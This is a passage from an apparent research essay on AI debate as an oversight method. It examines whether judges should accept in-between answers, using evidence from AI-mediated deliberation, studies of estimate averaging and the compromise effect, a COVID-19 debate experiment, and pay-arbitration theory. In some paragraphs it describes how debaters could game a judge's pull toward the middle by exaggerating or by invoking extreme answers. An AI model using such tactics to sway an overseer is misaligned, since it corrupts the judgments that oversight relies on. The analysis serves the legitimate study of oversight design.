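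In consensus-seeking debate, a strong model paired with a weaker one often gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement, and the pair's score was near the average of their individual scores. Chen and colleagues explain this as a loss of information. What the models agree on is only part of what they said, so an ideal judge can't learn more from it than from the full discussion. But a weak judge may not be able to use the full discussion, which may be why seeking agreement helped the small judges in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

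Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate should be at least as good as the other two. The proof is less impressive than it sounds because it compares the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, and it assumes that collaborative debaters have the goal of informing the judge. Developers would need a way to give debaters that goal. In the experiment, the researchers simply asked the debaters to inform the judge.

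Collaborative debate also couldn't produce an in-between answer on the main task, because an answer either contained a mistake or didn't. But a judge who reads both sides' concessions can more easily see that the truth lies between their positions, and she can say so if the rules allow it.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI system called the Habermas Machine writes answers that neither side proposed, although it mediates between people, not AI debaters. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. The groups usually had five members and discussed British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

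Each member privately writes a short opinion. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, and the members then rank the leading statements themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and they rank those too.

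The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, a member of each group acted as mediator and earned a bonus for every statement the others preferred to the machine's. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and outside raters found no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions. When a statement was revised in response to members' criticism, they preferred the new version to the original about two-thirds of the time.

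People's own views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. There was no such change when people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. Results were similar with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, although some disagreements, including the one over Brexit, didn't shift.

Tessler and colleagues also used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Ninety-six per cent of the group statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions. Minority views had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements, which matched the minority's average size, and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The machine can therefore reliably write in-between statements without anyone listing the options first.

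### What people endorse and what is true

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and these need not be true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The pupils who disagree about whether seven times eight is 56 or 58 could both endorse "It's somewhere in the high fifties." That is true but less useful than 56, which one of them would reject.

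Even people who endorse a statement may not believe it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the "common ground" the system looks for is a set of claims that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. Tessler and colleagues likewise say that someone may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process without entirely agreeing with it. Such an endorsement is a good reason to accept a political settlement, but it gives a developer little evidence about how many defects a test catches.

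Critics have questioned the goal even for politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against real deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to maximise, what data to train on and how to combine people's views already assumes a purpose for deliberation. A commentary in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since people have limited time to read and reply. An agreement between representatives would be even weaker evidence, because the people themselves might not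 endorse it.

Endorsement is close to the right test for the flatmates' thermostat, but for the car accident a developer could keep the drafting step and replace the endorsement test. One model would read the case for blaming the brakes and the case for blaming the speed, then draft several explanations that neither witness gave. Each draft would become the claim in a single-claim debate. The judge could then consider a combined explanation without having to accept it just because both witnesses did.

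## The view that the middle deserves no reward for being the middle

The Habermas Machine can write an in-between statement about almost any question, including one where one side is simply right. This is a reason to be cautious about every proposal so far. A judge who is allowed to accept an in-between answer may do so because it seems balanced or because neither side will complain much. If she does this often, training will teach debaters to sound moderate whatever the evidence.

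People who hold this view think an answer's position between two others is no reason to believe it, but they can still accept that the truth sometimes lies between two sides.

### The argument to moderation

Suppose one engineer says that a bridge can carry lorries of up to 10 tonnes, and another says 40. The council sets the limit at 25 only because it is halfway between the two. This is an argument to moderation. If the first engineer is right, a driver who obeys the limit may bring the bridge down. The limit might turn out to be correct, but the council has no reason to think so until someone tests the bridge.

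The middle also moves when the sides do. Suppose Alice and Bob are arguing about how many parts in a large delivery are faulty. Alice says 20 and Bob says 80, so a judge who splits the difference says 50. If Bob had said 200, the judge would have said 110, and Bob would have raised the answer by 60 without any new evidence. A debater who expects the judge to do this has a reason to exaggerate, as do the parties to a pay dispute when they expect an arbitrator to split the difference.

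In an assigned-answer debate, the midpoint is even less informative, because the developer chose both numbers. It is 50 if she assigns 20 and 80, and 60 if she assigns 40 and 80. A judge who picks the midpoint therefore gives her no information beyond the numbers she assigned.

Answers that aren't numbers have the same problem. "The brakes and the speed together" is a good explanation of the car accident because there is evidence that both mattered. If the second witness had blamed an owl, "the brakes and the owl together" would have been just as much of a compromise, but nobody should believe it without evidence that an owl played a part. "It depends" can also sound wise without being right. Bob can test the claim that a medicine is safe for adults but not for children, whereas there is very little for him to test in the claim that it has both benefits and risks.

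An in-between answer can still have good support. A count of all 100 defects shows that the factory's inspection test catches 50, and that count would be just as convincing if nobody had suggested 20 or 80. Splitting the difference on the flatmates' thermostat may be fair because each flatmate's wishes matter, but the one who wants 22 degrees could claim to want 26 and then accept 22 as a compromise.

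A harder case for this view is when the two answers are themselves evidence, because each comes from someone honestly trying to estimate the same number.

### Averaging and choosing

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on different sides of it. When this happens, the average of the two always has a smaller error than the estimates have on average. If both estimates fall on the same side, their average is off by exactly as much as they are on average.

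Suppose one inspector estimates that the factory's test catches 20 defects and another estimates 80, so the average is 50. The last column of the table shows how often a judge must pick the better estimate for choosing between the two to have a smaller expected error than averaging them.

| True figure | Error of 20 | Error of 80 | Error of the average | How often the judge must choose correctly |
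| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 | Choosing never wins |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Choosing never wins |
| 70 | 50 | 10 | 20 | More than 75% |
| 90 | 70 | 10 | 40 | More than 50% |

If the two estimates are 20 and 80, their average is exactly right when the truth is 50. If the truth is 90, the average is 40 off, while the better estimate is only 10 off. Tossing a coin between the estimates would also be 40 off on average, so a judge who has learned anything from the debate about which estimate is better should choose one instead of averaging. A truth of 70 lies between the two estimates, but the average is still further from it than the better estimate is. The average beats both estimates only if the truth is between 35 and 65, the middle half of the gap.

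So the case for averaging is strongest when the judge can't tell which estimate is better. Since debate is meant to help her tell, averaging is an odd thing to build into it. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84 per cent of the time. If judges did as well on numerical questions, their choices would beat averaging in the last two rows.

People sometimes undervalue averaging. Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly believe the average of two estimates is no more accurate than a typical individual estimate. This mistake was less common when the estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, or when the experimenters made this easier to see.

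In *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014), 285 students answered general-knowledge questions twice and then gave a final answer. They were more likely to combine their two estimates when the gap between them was larger, as if they were hedging against a big mistake. This was sensible, since students who did something else failed to beat a simple average. But the students had only their own two guesses, with no debate to help them choose. If a judge hedges in the same way, Bob gains twice by moving from 80 to 200, because the midpoint rises and she is more likely to use it.

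### How often the truth lies between two estimates

A simple model gives a benchmark. Suppose each of two estimates is independently too high with probability *p* and otherwise too low. The chance that one is too high and the other too low is then:

2*p*(1 − *p*)

The truth lies between two people's independent estimates 50 per cent of the time if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. This falls to 32 per cent if 80 per cent of estimates are too high, and to 18 per cent if 90 per cent are. When both people share a bias, the truth therefore lies outside their two estimates most of the time.

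Measured rates for one person guessing twice are near the bottom of this range. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reports two experiments with nearly 2,400 people in total. Each person answered ten questions with percentage answers, such as how much of the world's tea is produced in China, and then answered the same ten again. The second time, some simply guessed again, while others answered as they thought a friend with very different views would.

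| Second estimate | Truth between the two, first experiment | Truth between the two, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own second guess | 21% | 18% |
| Guess as a disagreeing friend | 36% | 42% |

Even when people made a second estimate that was meant to disagree with their first, the truth lay outside the two estimates more often than between them. Two copies of one AI model may be more like a person guessing twice than like two different people, because they learned from the same data and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If so, two debaters who honestly estimate a number will often both be too high or both too low, and the midpoint won't correct that.

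These rates don't apply to assigned answers, because a developer can make the truth lie between them as often as she likes by setting them far apart. If the assigned answers are 0 and 100, for example, the number of defects that a factory's test catches can't fall outside that range. But the midpoint is 50 for every test, so it doesn't help the factory estimate how many defects its own test catches.

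Van de Calseyde and Efendić also found that the value of a contrary opinion depends on how hard the question is. On hard questions, where first guesses were far from the truth, averaging in the imagined friend's answer helped more than averaging in an ordinary second guess. On easy questions, the first guess was already close, and averaging in the friend's answer moved the estimate away from the truth. A debater assigned a wrong answer resembles that friend. Giving the debater's number some weight might help a judge who knows nothing, but it would mislead one who had nearly worked out the answer.

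When two sides give probabilities, the right conclusion may lie outside the range between them, even if both are correct. Suppose a part is equally likely to be faulty or sound before testing. One test alone would raise the chance of a fault to 60 per cent, and a second, independent test alone would raise it to 80 per cent. Together they raise it to about 86 per cent, but a judge who averaged the two figures would say 70. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people typically average numerical probabilities but tend to conclude "very likely" when several forecasters say "likely". Either response can be right. If Alice and Bob have read different tests, the judge should combine the evidence, but if they have interpreted the same test differently, she has more reason to average.

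### The pull towards middle options

In the cases so far, the judge could either average the two sides' answers or trust one side. Research on shopping suggests that people are also drawn to a middle option when someone else offers it.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products that differed in two ways. Calculators with more functions, for instance, were also more likely to need repair. Twenty-six per cent chose a calculator with 16 functions when it was at one end of a set of three, and 48 per cent did when it was in the middle. Simonson calls this the compromise effect. Across eleven such comparisons, a product's share was on average about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine.

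The result for calculator batteries is more troubling for debate, because an option that nobody could buy changed the students' choices by 26 points. All the students could choose either a 12-hour battery with a 2 per cent risk of corrosion or a 14-hour battery with a 4 per cent risk. They also read about a third battery that wasn't available. When the third was a 10-hour battery with no risk, the 12-hour one was in the middle, and 66 per cent chose it. When the third was a 16-hour battery with a 6 per cent risk, the 14-hour one was in the middle, and only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour one.

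Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can most easily justify. The middle option is easy to justify because it combines some of both features and limits how badly wrong they can be. He expected the effect to be stronger when students thought their classmates would evaluate their choices. The effect was stronger in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main study the difference was small and not significant. So there is only weak evidence that making a judge answerable for her verdicts would push her further towards the middle.

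Choosing the middle calculator can be reasonable, because there is no correct calculator and the buyer may not know how many functions she will use. On a factual question, the same caution can guarantee a wrong answer. If the factory's machine catches either 20 defects or 80, a judge who says 50 avoids the risk of being off by 60 but is certain to be off by 30.

In 1992, Simonson and Tversky proposed a more general hypothesis, extremeness aversion, that people find an option more attractive when it is intermediate than when it is extreme. In a summary of later research, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) lists conditions that strengthen the compromise effect, including being unable to opt out of choosing and lacking information. A judge in an AI debate usually has to give a verdict and always knows less than the debaters, so if the finding carries over, she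 should be drawn to an intermediate answer.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for middle options carries over from shops to courts. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments. People rated the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. By this pattern, a murder conviction should look more reasonable to jurors who could also have convicted the defendant of something worse. People also rated an option more favourably when a similar but clearly inferior option appeared beside it. A debater could exploit this second effect by mentioning a careless version of its own answer and then improving on it.

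Leaving out the middle can also affect a verdict. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options* discusses the trial of Ronald August, a Detroit policeman, over a killing at the Algiers Motel in 1967. The judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, and the jury acquitted August. Many lawyers believed that the missing verdicts caused the acquittal. That is only their opinion about one case, and the defence had also objected to the judge's decision, which suggests that it didn't obviously help August. Still, removing the middle option doesn't make a choice neutral, because jurors who think a defendant is guilty of something less than the charge have to either convict him of too much or acquit him.

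None of these experiments used an AI judge. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) comes closer, with an experiment on the compromise effect in which language models play particular people and choose between products. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. But the experiment measures how well a model predicts a shopper's choice. A model that did this perfectly might still have no preference for answers in the middle when judging how many defects a test catches.

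### When one side is right

A judge who leans towards the middle does the most harm when one side is completely right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied such cases using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles and labelled true or false. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The researchers also ran consultancies for comparison.

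The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

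Debate's final lead over consultancy was 10 points overall, 15 among people with mainstream views and just under 5 among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance. Consultants did particular damage to people who had started out right. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct verdict to an incorrect one in 23 per cent of consultancies but only 9 per cent of debates.

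Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. With no special instructions, GPT-4o was right in 69.8 per cent of debates, about the same as people. When the researchers told it to judge as if it were one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs, accuracy rose to 77.3 per cent, and to 78.5 per cent if the debaters also knew those details. The researchers also tested claims about climate change. According to the conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points among human judges across the two subjects.

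These judges could answer only "true" or "false", and after a debate they usually answered correctly. If they had been allowed to answer "partly true" and had done so whenever both debaters sounded reasonable, each of those answers would have been wrong according to the experts' labels.

Their confidence is less impressive. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who reported 50 per cent on every claim would have scored 0.25, so the debate judges did only slightly better than that and the consultancy judges did much worse. Both groups were too sure of themselves, which is a reason for judges to say when they are unsure.

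The study is good evidence that debate can help people when one side is right, but it doesn't show how often one side is right, because the researchers looked for claims with a definite true or false label. Earlier experimenters had similarly looked for questions with a correct option among the listed answers. Many public disputes about COVID-19 were about how much a measure helped and whom it helped, and both sides can easily be wrong on such questions.

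### Admitting in-between answers without favouring them

Supporters of in-between answers can agree with nearly all of this. They want a judge to be able to accept "the brakes and the speed together" when the evidence supports it, which doesn't require favoring an answer for combining two others. The remaining disagreement is about whether real judges can be trusted with that option.

The best argument for keeping the forced choice is that it stops a judge's bias towards the middle from changing who wins. Suppose the evidence about the delivery points to 60 faulty parts, but the judge is drawn halfway towards the midpoint of the debaters' answers. If they say 20 and 80, the midpoint is 50 and her estimate is 55. She still picks 80 as the closer answer, as an unbiased judge would, because being drawn part of the way to the midpoint can never take her past it. If Bob says 200 instead of 80,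 the midpoint is 110 and her estimate rises to 85, but 20 is still closer than 200, so Bob loses.

This protection can make the answer less accurate, though. When the two sides offer 20 and 80, the biased judge would be 5 off if she could write down her own number, but the forced choice is 20 off. When Bob says 200, her own number would be 25 off, and the forced choice is 40 off. The forced choice does better when one side is right. If the true number is 80, she picks 80, but she would have written 65.

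A single-claim debate avoids much of the bias without this drawback. If the judge hears only the claim that the delivery contains between 55 and 65 faulty parts, she can't favour it for lying between two other answers, because she hasn't heard them. She also needs a way to say that she can't tell. Otherwise she may accept a moderate claim just to express doubt, and people seem to lean towards the middle more when they can't opt out.

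Alice could still bring the extremes back herself by saying that some inspectors put the number at 20 and others at 200, so that her 60 sounds moderate. Judging by the batteries that nobody could buy, this might work even if no one defends 20 or 200. Bob can point out the trick, but he has little reason to if he is using it too.

Before trusting a judge, a developer can test for a bias toward the middle by showing the judge the same evidence and claim twice, changing only the other answers that the debaters mention. If the judge accepts "between 55 and 65" when the others are 20 and 80 but rejects it when they are 60 and 200, the claim's position relative to the other answers is affecting the verdict. The developer should also include questions where one side is exactly right, because a judge who always chose the middle would get a perfect score if every correct answer were in the middle.

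## What arbitration shows about forcing a choice and splitting the difference

Both sides have a reason to exaggerate if the judge will split the difference, but a judge who has to pick one side may find that neither is good. Unions and employers have dealt with both problems for decades. When they can't agree on pay, an arbitrator often decides for them. Some arbitrators can choose a figure between the two positions, while others must pick one of them. Economists have studied how far apart the two sides' positions are under each rule.

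### Two ways to settle a pay dispute

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator hears both sides and may impose any settlement. Critics objected that negotiators who expected a compromise would stop making concessions, because each concession would pull the compromise towards the other side.

Carl Stevens proposed a remedy called final-offer arbitration in 1966, which Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) describe in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*. Each side submits one final offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. A union that asks for too much will probably lose to a more reasonable employer, so Stevens hoped that both sides would moderate their demands and settle by themselves. Major League Baseball has used the procedure since the 1970s. The United States has also used it for some disputes over medical bills since 2022, according to Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening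 (2024) in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*.

A judge who must pick one of two debaters' answers is like a final-offer arbitrator, while a judge who may name her own figure is more like a conventional arbitrator.

### Exaggerating to move the average

Suppose an arbitrator always awards the average of the two offers. A city offers its police a 4 per cent rise and the union asks for 8, so the award is 6. If the union asks for 12 instead, the award is 8. The city can bring it back to 6 by offering nothing, but then the union can ask for 16. Whatever the other side offers, each side can move the award half a point in its own favour by making its offer one point more extreme, so neither has a reason to stop. If the rules allow only offers from 0 to 100, the sides will offer 0 and 100, and the award will be 50 regardless of what rise the police deserve.

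An arbitrator who also considers the facts doesn't remove this incentive. Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, describes an arbitrator who thinks *c* is fair and hears offers of *a* and *b*. She gives her own view a weight of *w*, so the award is:

*wc* + (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*)/2

If *w* is 0.8, raising the union's demand by one point still raises the award by a tenth of a point. Armstrong proves that both sides will keep moving apart, even if they strongly dislike risk. The incentive disappears only when *w* is 1, which means the arbitrator ignores the offers.

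In *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber found that arbitrators gave more weight to the facts and less to the offers when the offers were far apart. A side therefore gains less by exaggerating than it would if arbitrators simply averaged the offers, but it still gains something. In Armstrong's model, parties who don't mind risk still make extreme offers to an arbitrator who behaves this way. Her award may then be reasonable, because it depends mostly on her own view, but she learns almost nothing from the offers.

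An arbitrator's award can fall near the midpoint even if she didn't split the difference, because the two sides may have guessed what she would think fair and placed their offers on either side of it.

### Where the offers go when the arbitrator must choose

Debaters who are rewarded only for winning both move to the median of the estimates they expect from the judge. A union in arbitration also cares about the size of the award, so it may prefer an even chance of a large rise to a certain win with a small one.

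Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what such parties should offer. Suppose the city wants the lowest possible award and the union wants the highest. Neither knows exactly what the arbitrator will think fair, but they agree on the probabilities. Let *F* be the chance that her preferred award falls below the midpoint of the two offers, and let *f* be the probability density at that midpoint, which is the chance per pound that her preferred award falls there.

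If the union raises its offer *b* by a small amount, it gains that amount whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*. But the midpoint also rises by half as much, so the union loses some cases it would have won, and each of these costs it the whole gap between the offers, *b* − *a*. The union has no reason to move when the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − *F* = (*b* − *a*)*f*/2

The city's best offer satisfies the same condition with *F* on the left. Both can be true only if *F* is one half, so the midpoint of the offers is the arbitrator's median. The gap between the offers is then:

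*b* − *a* = 1/*f*

Suppose the dispute is about a rise in weekly pay, and the arbitrator's preferred award follows a normal distribution with a median of £50 and a standard deviation of £10. The density at the median is about 0.04 per pound, so the offers are about £25 apart, at £37.50 and £62.50. The table shows what happens if the city offers £37.50 and the union offers something other than £62.50.

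| Union's offer | Chance that the union wins | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | 73% | £46.70 |
| £62.50 | 50% | £50.00 |
| £75 | 27% | £47.50 |

The union can win nearly three-quarters of the time by asking for £50, but it does better by asking for £62.50 and losing half its cases.

If the arbitrator's preferred award is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the density is 0.01 and the gap between the offers is £100. The city offers nothing and the union asks for £100, just as they would if the arbitrator averaged the two offers. Brams and Merrill found that for most common distributions the offers are at least two standard deviations apart.

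Parties who dislike risk make offers that are closer together. In one of Armstrong's examples, the offers are 1.26 standard deviations apart, compared with about 2.5 when the parties are indifferent to risk. Farber showed that if one side dislikes risk more than the other, it makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often.

Armstrong also considers a rule that rewards the closer offer more strongly, by awarding twice the closer offer minus the farther one. In the £50 dispute, the offers would become more moderate, at about £45.80 and £54.20, but the award would still be about £62.50 if the union wins and about £37.50 if the city wins.

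### Police pay in New Jersey

In 1977, New Jersey passed an arbitration law for police and firefighters, who had no right to strike. The two sides could use conventional arbitration if both agreed. Otherwise they had to use final-offer arbitration. The same panel of arbitrators handled both kinds. Ashenfelter and Bloom collected the results of police disputes from the first three years. The pay figures below are average percentage rises.

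| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employers' final offers | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Unions' final offers | 7.1 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Final-offer awards | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Conventional awards | 6.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Final-offer cases won by unions | 68% | 65% | 73% |

The unions won about two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases because they asked for roughly what the arbitrators already thought fair, while the employers offered much less. Ashenfelter and Bloom estimated that in 1980 the arbitrators thought a rise of about 8.3 per cent was fair on average, under both procedures, but the average midpoint of the offers was only 7.1 per cent. The unions' high win rate therefore does not show that the arbitrators favoured them. The simple model of a neutral arbitrator who picks the closer offer fitted the data for 1979 and 1980, but not for 1978, when the system was new.

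A developer could make the same mistake about AI debates. If debaters who choose high figures win 73 per cent of the time, the true figure isn't necessarily high, because their opponents may just be choosing figures that are much too low.

The gap between the unions' and employers' offers was smaller than the formula predicts for parties who don't mind risk. In 1980, the estimated standard deviation of the arbitrators' preferred awards was between 1.5 and 2.1 points, depending on the procedure, which implies a gap of 3.7 to 5.3 points. The actual gap was 2.8 points. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the unions disliked risk more than the employers did, which would explain some of the difference. The estimates also include differences between towns that the negotiators probably knew about, so the negotiators may have been less uncertain than the estimates suggest.

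Other evidence suggests that arbitrators keep the same standard when the rule changes. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, gave practising arbitrators 25 imaginary cases. The arbitrators had much the same idea of an appropriate award whether they could set the award themselves or had to choose one side's offer. When they had to choose, they chose the offer closer to that award. So if awards differ between the two procedures, the likely reasons are the limits on what an arbitrator can award and how the parties respond to those limits.

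### A third offer in Iowa

Iowa's 1974 law on bargaining with public employees gave the arbitrator a third option. A neutral fact-finder first looked into the dispute and recommended terms. If the two sides still disagreed, the arbitrator could choose, for each disputed item, the employer's offer, the union's offer or the fact-finder's recommendation.

The formula for two offers can be extended to include a fact-finder's recommendation as a third option. Suppose the fact-finder recommends £50 in the earlier dispute, and both sides know this before they make their offers. The union now risks less by asking for more, because if it loses, it will usually get £50 instead of the city's £37.50. Its best offer rises from £62.50 to about £65, and the city's falls to about £35, so the two sides move slightly further apart. But the arbitrator chooses the recommendation about 55 per cent of the time,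 and the average gap between the award and the figure she thinks fair falls from about £6.60 to about £3.90.

This is encouraging for in-between answers, because a middle option can help the judge even if neither side moves towards it. But it matters where that option comes from. Iowa's fact-finder had investigated the dispute and had no stake in it. A party that recommended a middle option would still be trying to win, and averaging the offers would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

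### Combined arbitration

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1986) proposed a rule that should lead the two sides to make the same offer. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the two offers, she must choose the closer offer, as in final-offer arbitration. If it lies outside them, she imposes her preferred award. If the offers meet or cross, the final-offer rule applies.

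Suppose the employer offers £37.50 and the union, which is asking for £62.50, considers asking for £1 more. Under ordinary final-offer arbitration, the union would gain £1 in half of all cases, or 50p on average. But the midpoint between the offers would rise by 50p, and there is about a 2 per cent chance that the arbitrator's figure falls within those 50p. The arbitrator would then choose the employer's offer instead of the union's, and the union would lose £25. That loss also averages 50p, so the union has no reason to ask for more.

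Under the combined rule, the loss is the same but the gain is smaller. When the arbitrator's figure is above £62.50, she imposes it anyway, so a higher offer doesn't help the union. It gains only when her figure is between £50 and £62.50, which happens 39 per cent of the time. It would gain 39p and lose 50p, so it should lower its offer instead. The city has the same reason to raise its own, and both sides keep moving their offers until they meet at £50. Brams and Merrill prove that this happens whenever the arbitrator's preferred awards have a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

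But once the offers meet, the arbitrator's own view of the case no longer affects the award. Even if she thinks £65 is fair, she has to award £50.

| Rule | Expected offers | Average distance between the award and the arbitrator's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final-offer | £37.50 and £62.50 | £6.60 |
| Final-offer with a third offer of £50 | £35 and £65 | £3.90 |
| Combined | £50 and £50 | £8.00 |
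| Arbitrator imposes her own view | No effect on the award | £0 |

The combined rule brings the sides together completely, but it also produces the awards furthest from the arbitrator's view. This is a problem if her view varies because she learns things about each case that the parties couldn't have predicted, since the rule then ignores useful information. If her view varies because she is inconsistent, a steady award of £50 may be better.

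### Bargaining in the laboratory

*A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) tested combined arbitration with 48 pairs of students. At the time, nobody had used it in a real dispute. Each pair divided $2 in a series of two-minute rounds by agreeing on a number. One student earned more from a higher number and the other from a lower one, and 500 gave them a dollar each. If they failed to agree, a computer acted as arbitrator. It drew its preferred number from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, and the students could see 100 earlier draws.

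In theory, the two sides' final offers should have been 425 and 575 under final-offer arbitration, and both 500 under combined arbitration. The students' actual offers did not differ significantly between the two rules. The two sides' offers were on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is almost exactly what the theory predicts for final-offer arbitration. But the students made similar offers under combined arbitration, where the theory predicts no gap, so they may have been following a rule of thumb, and the match may be a coincidence.

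The students also failed to agree most often under combined arbitration and least often under conventional arbitration, although the difference between combined and final-offer arbitration could be due to chance. Dickinson attributes this to excessive optimism on both sides. In related experiments, students who wanted a low number expected the arbitrator to prefer 466 on average, while those who wanted a high number expected 524. A negotiator who expects the arbitrator to favor her has less reason to compromise. Dickinson also cites evidence from baseball that less experienced negotiators make more optimistic salary offers.

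An earlier experiment also counted against Stevens's hope. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points. Disputes were much rarer without an arbitrator, when bargainers who failed to agree lost everything.

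Timing may explain some of these results. In most of the experiments, bargainers had to finish negotiating before they submitted their final offers. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, so they can keep negotiating after seeing each other's offers. Dorobiala and colleagues tested both arrangements with 204 students, in a game where one side knew more about the case than the other.

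| Procedure | Negotiations that ended in a dispute |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional | 41% |
| Final-offer, talks before the offers | 56% |
| Final-offer, talks after the offers | 37% |

The difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but final-offer arbitration clearly worked better when the two sides could negotiate over offers they had already committed to. Another experiment was more favourable to Stevens. Kritikos, in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, reports that a third of negotiations ended in a dispute under conventional arbitration, about 10 per cent without arbitration, and only slightly more under final-offer arbitration. Bargainers split the money equally 80 per cent of the time under final-offer arbitration, twice as often as without arbitration.

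Forcing a choice sometimes encourages the parties to compromise, but not reliably. The results seem to depend on when they can talk and how optimistic they are. The simple theory doesn't include either factor.

### Paying debaters for winning or for the outcome

Most AI debaters differ from a union in one important way, which is that they earn reward for winning and have no stake in the figure the judge accepts. The earlier algebra can cover both cases. Suppose each party cares about the award but also gets a bonus worth *V* pounds if the arbitrator chooses its offer. Losing now costs the bonus as well as the gap, so the gap between the offers becomes:

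*b* − *a* = 1/*f* − *V*

In the £50 dispute, a bonus worth £10 would shrink the gap from £25 to £15, and a bonus of £25 or more would close it. Debaters who care only about winning are the extreme case, where the bonus outweighs everything else. So the arbitration result is no reason to expect ordinary debate training to push debaters' answers further apart when they can choose those answers freely.

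Splitting the difference would matter if a debater had its own stake in the figure, or if the developer set up the rewards badly. Suppose the developer lets the judge name any number of defects, and rewards Alice more when the number is low and Bob more when it is high. This recreates the pay dispute. If the judge gives any weight to the midpoint of their claims, Alice should say 0 and Bob 100. The developer can prevent this by having the judge estimate the number from the evidence before hearing either figure.

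In an assigned-answer debate, the developer fixes both answers, so the debaters can't exaggerate or moderate them, whether the judge must choose one or can split the difference. They can still choose one-sided evidence, and experience with arbitration suggests they will learn to. In *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl (2003) studied a final-offer system in which the parties could hire expert agents. Early on, the agents may have helped correct the parties' overconfidence. Later, nearly everyone hired one, mainly to influence the decision.

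### A settlement and a fact

The other main difference is that arbitration produces a settlement. There is no true pay rise for a New Jersey police officer for an arbitrator to discover, so researchers mostly ask whether a rule helps the parties agree. Agreement saves the parties time and money, and they are usually the best judges of what they can accept. But agreeing on a figure doesn't make it true, so dispute rates from the laboratory are weak evidence about which debate rule would lead to true answers.

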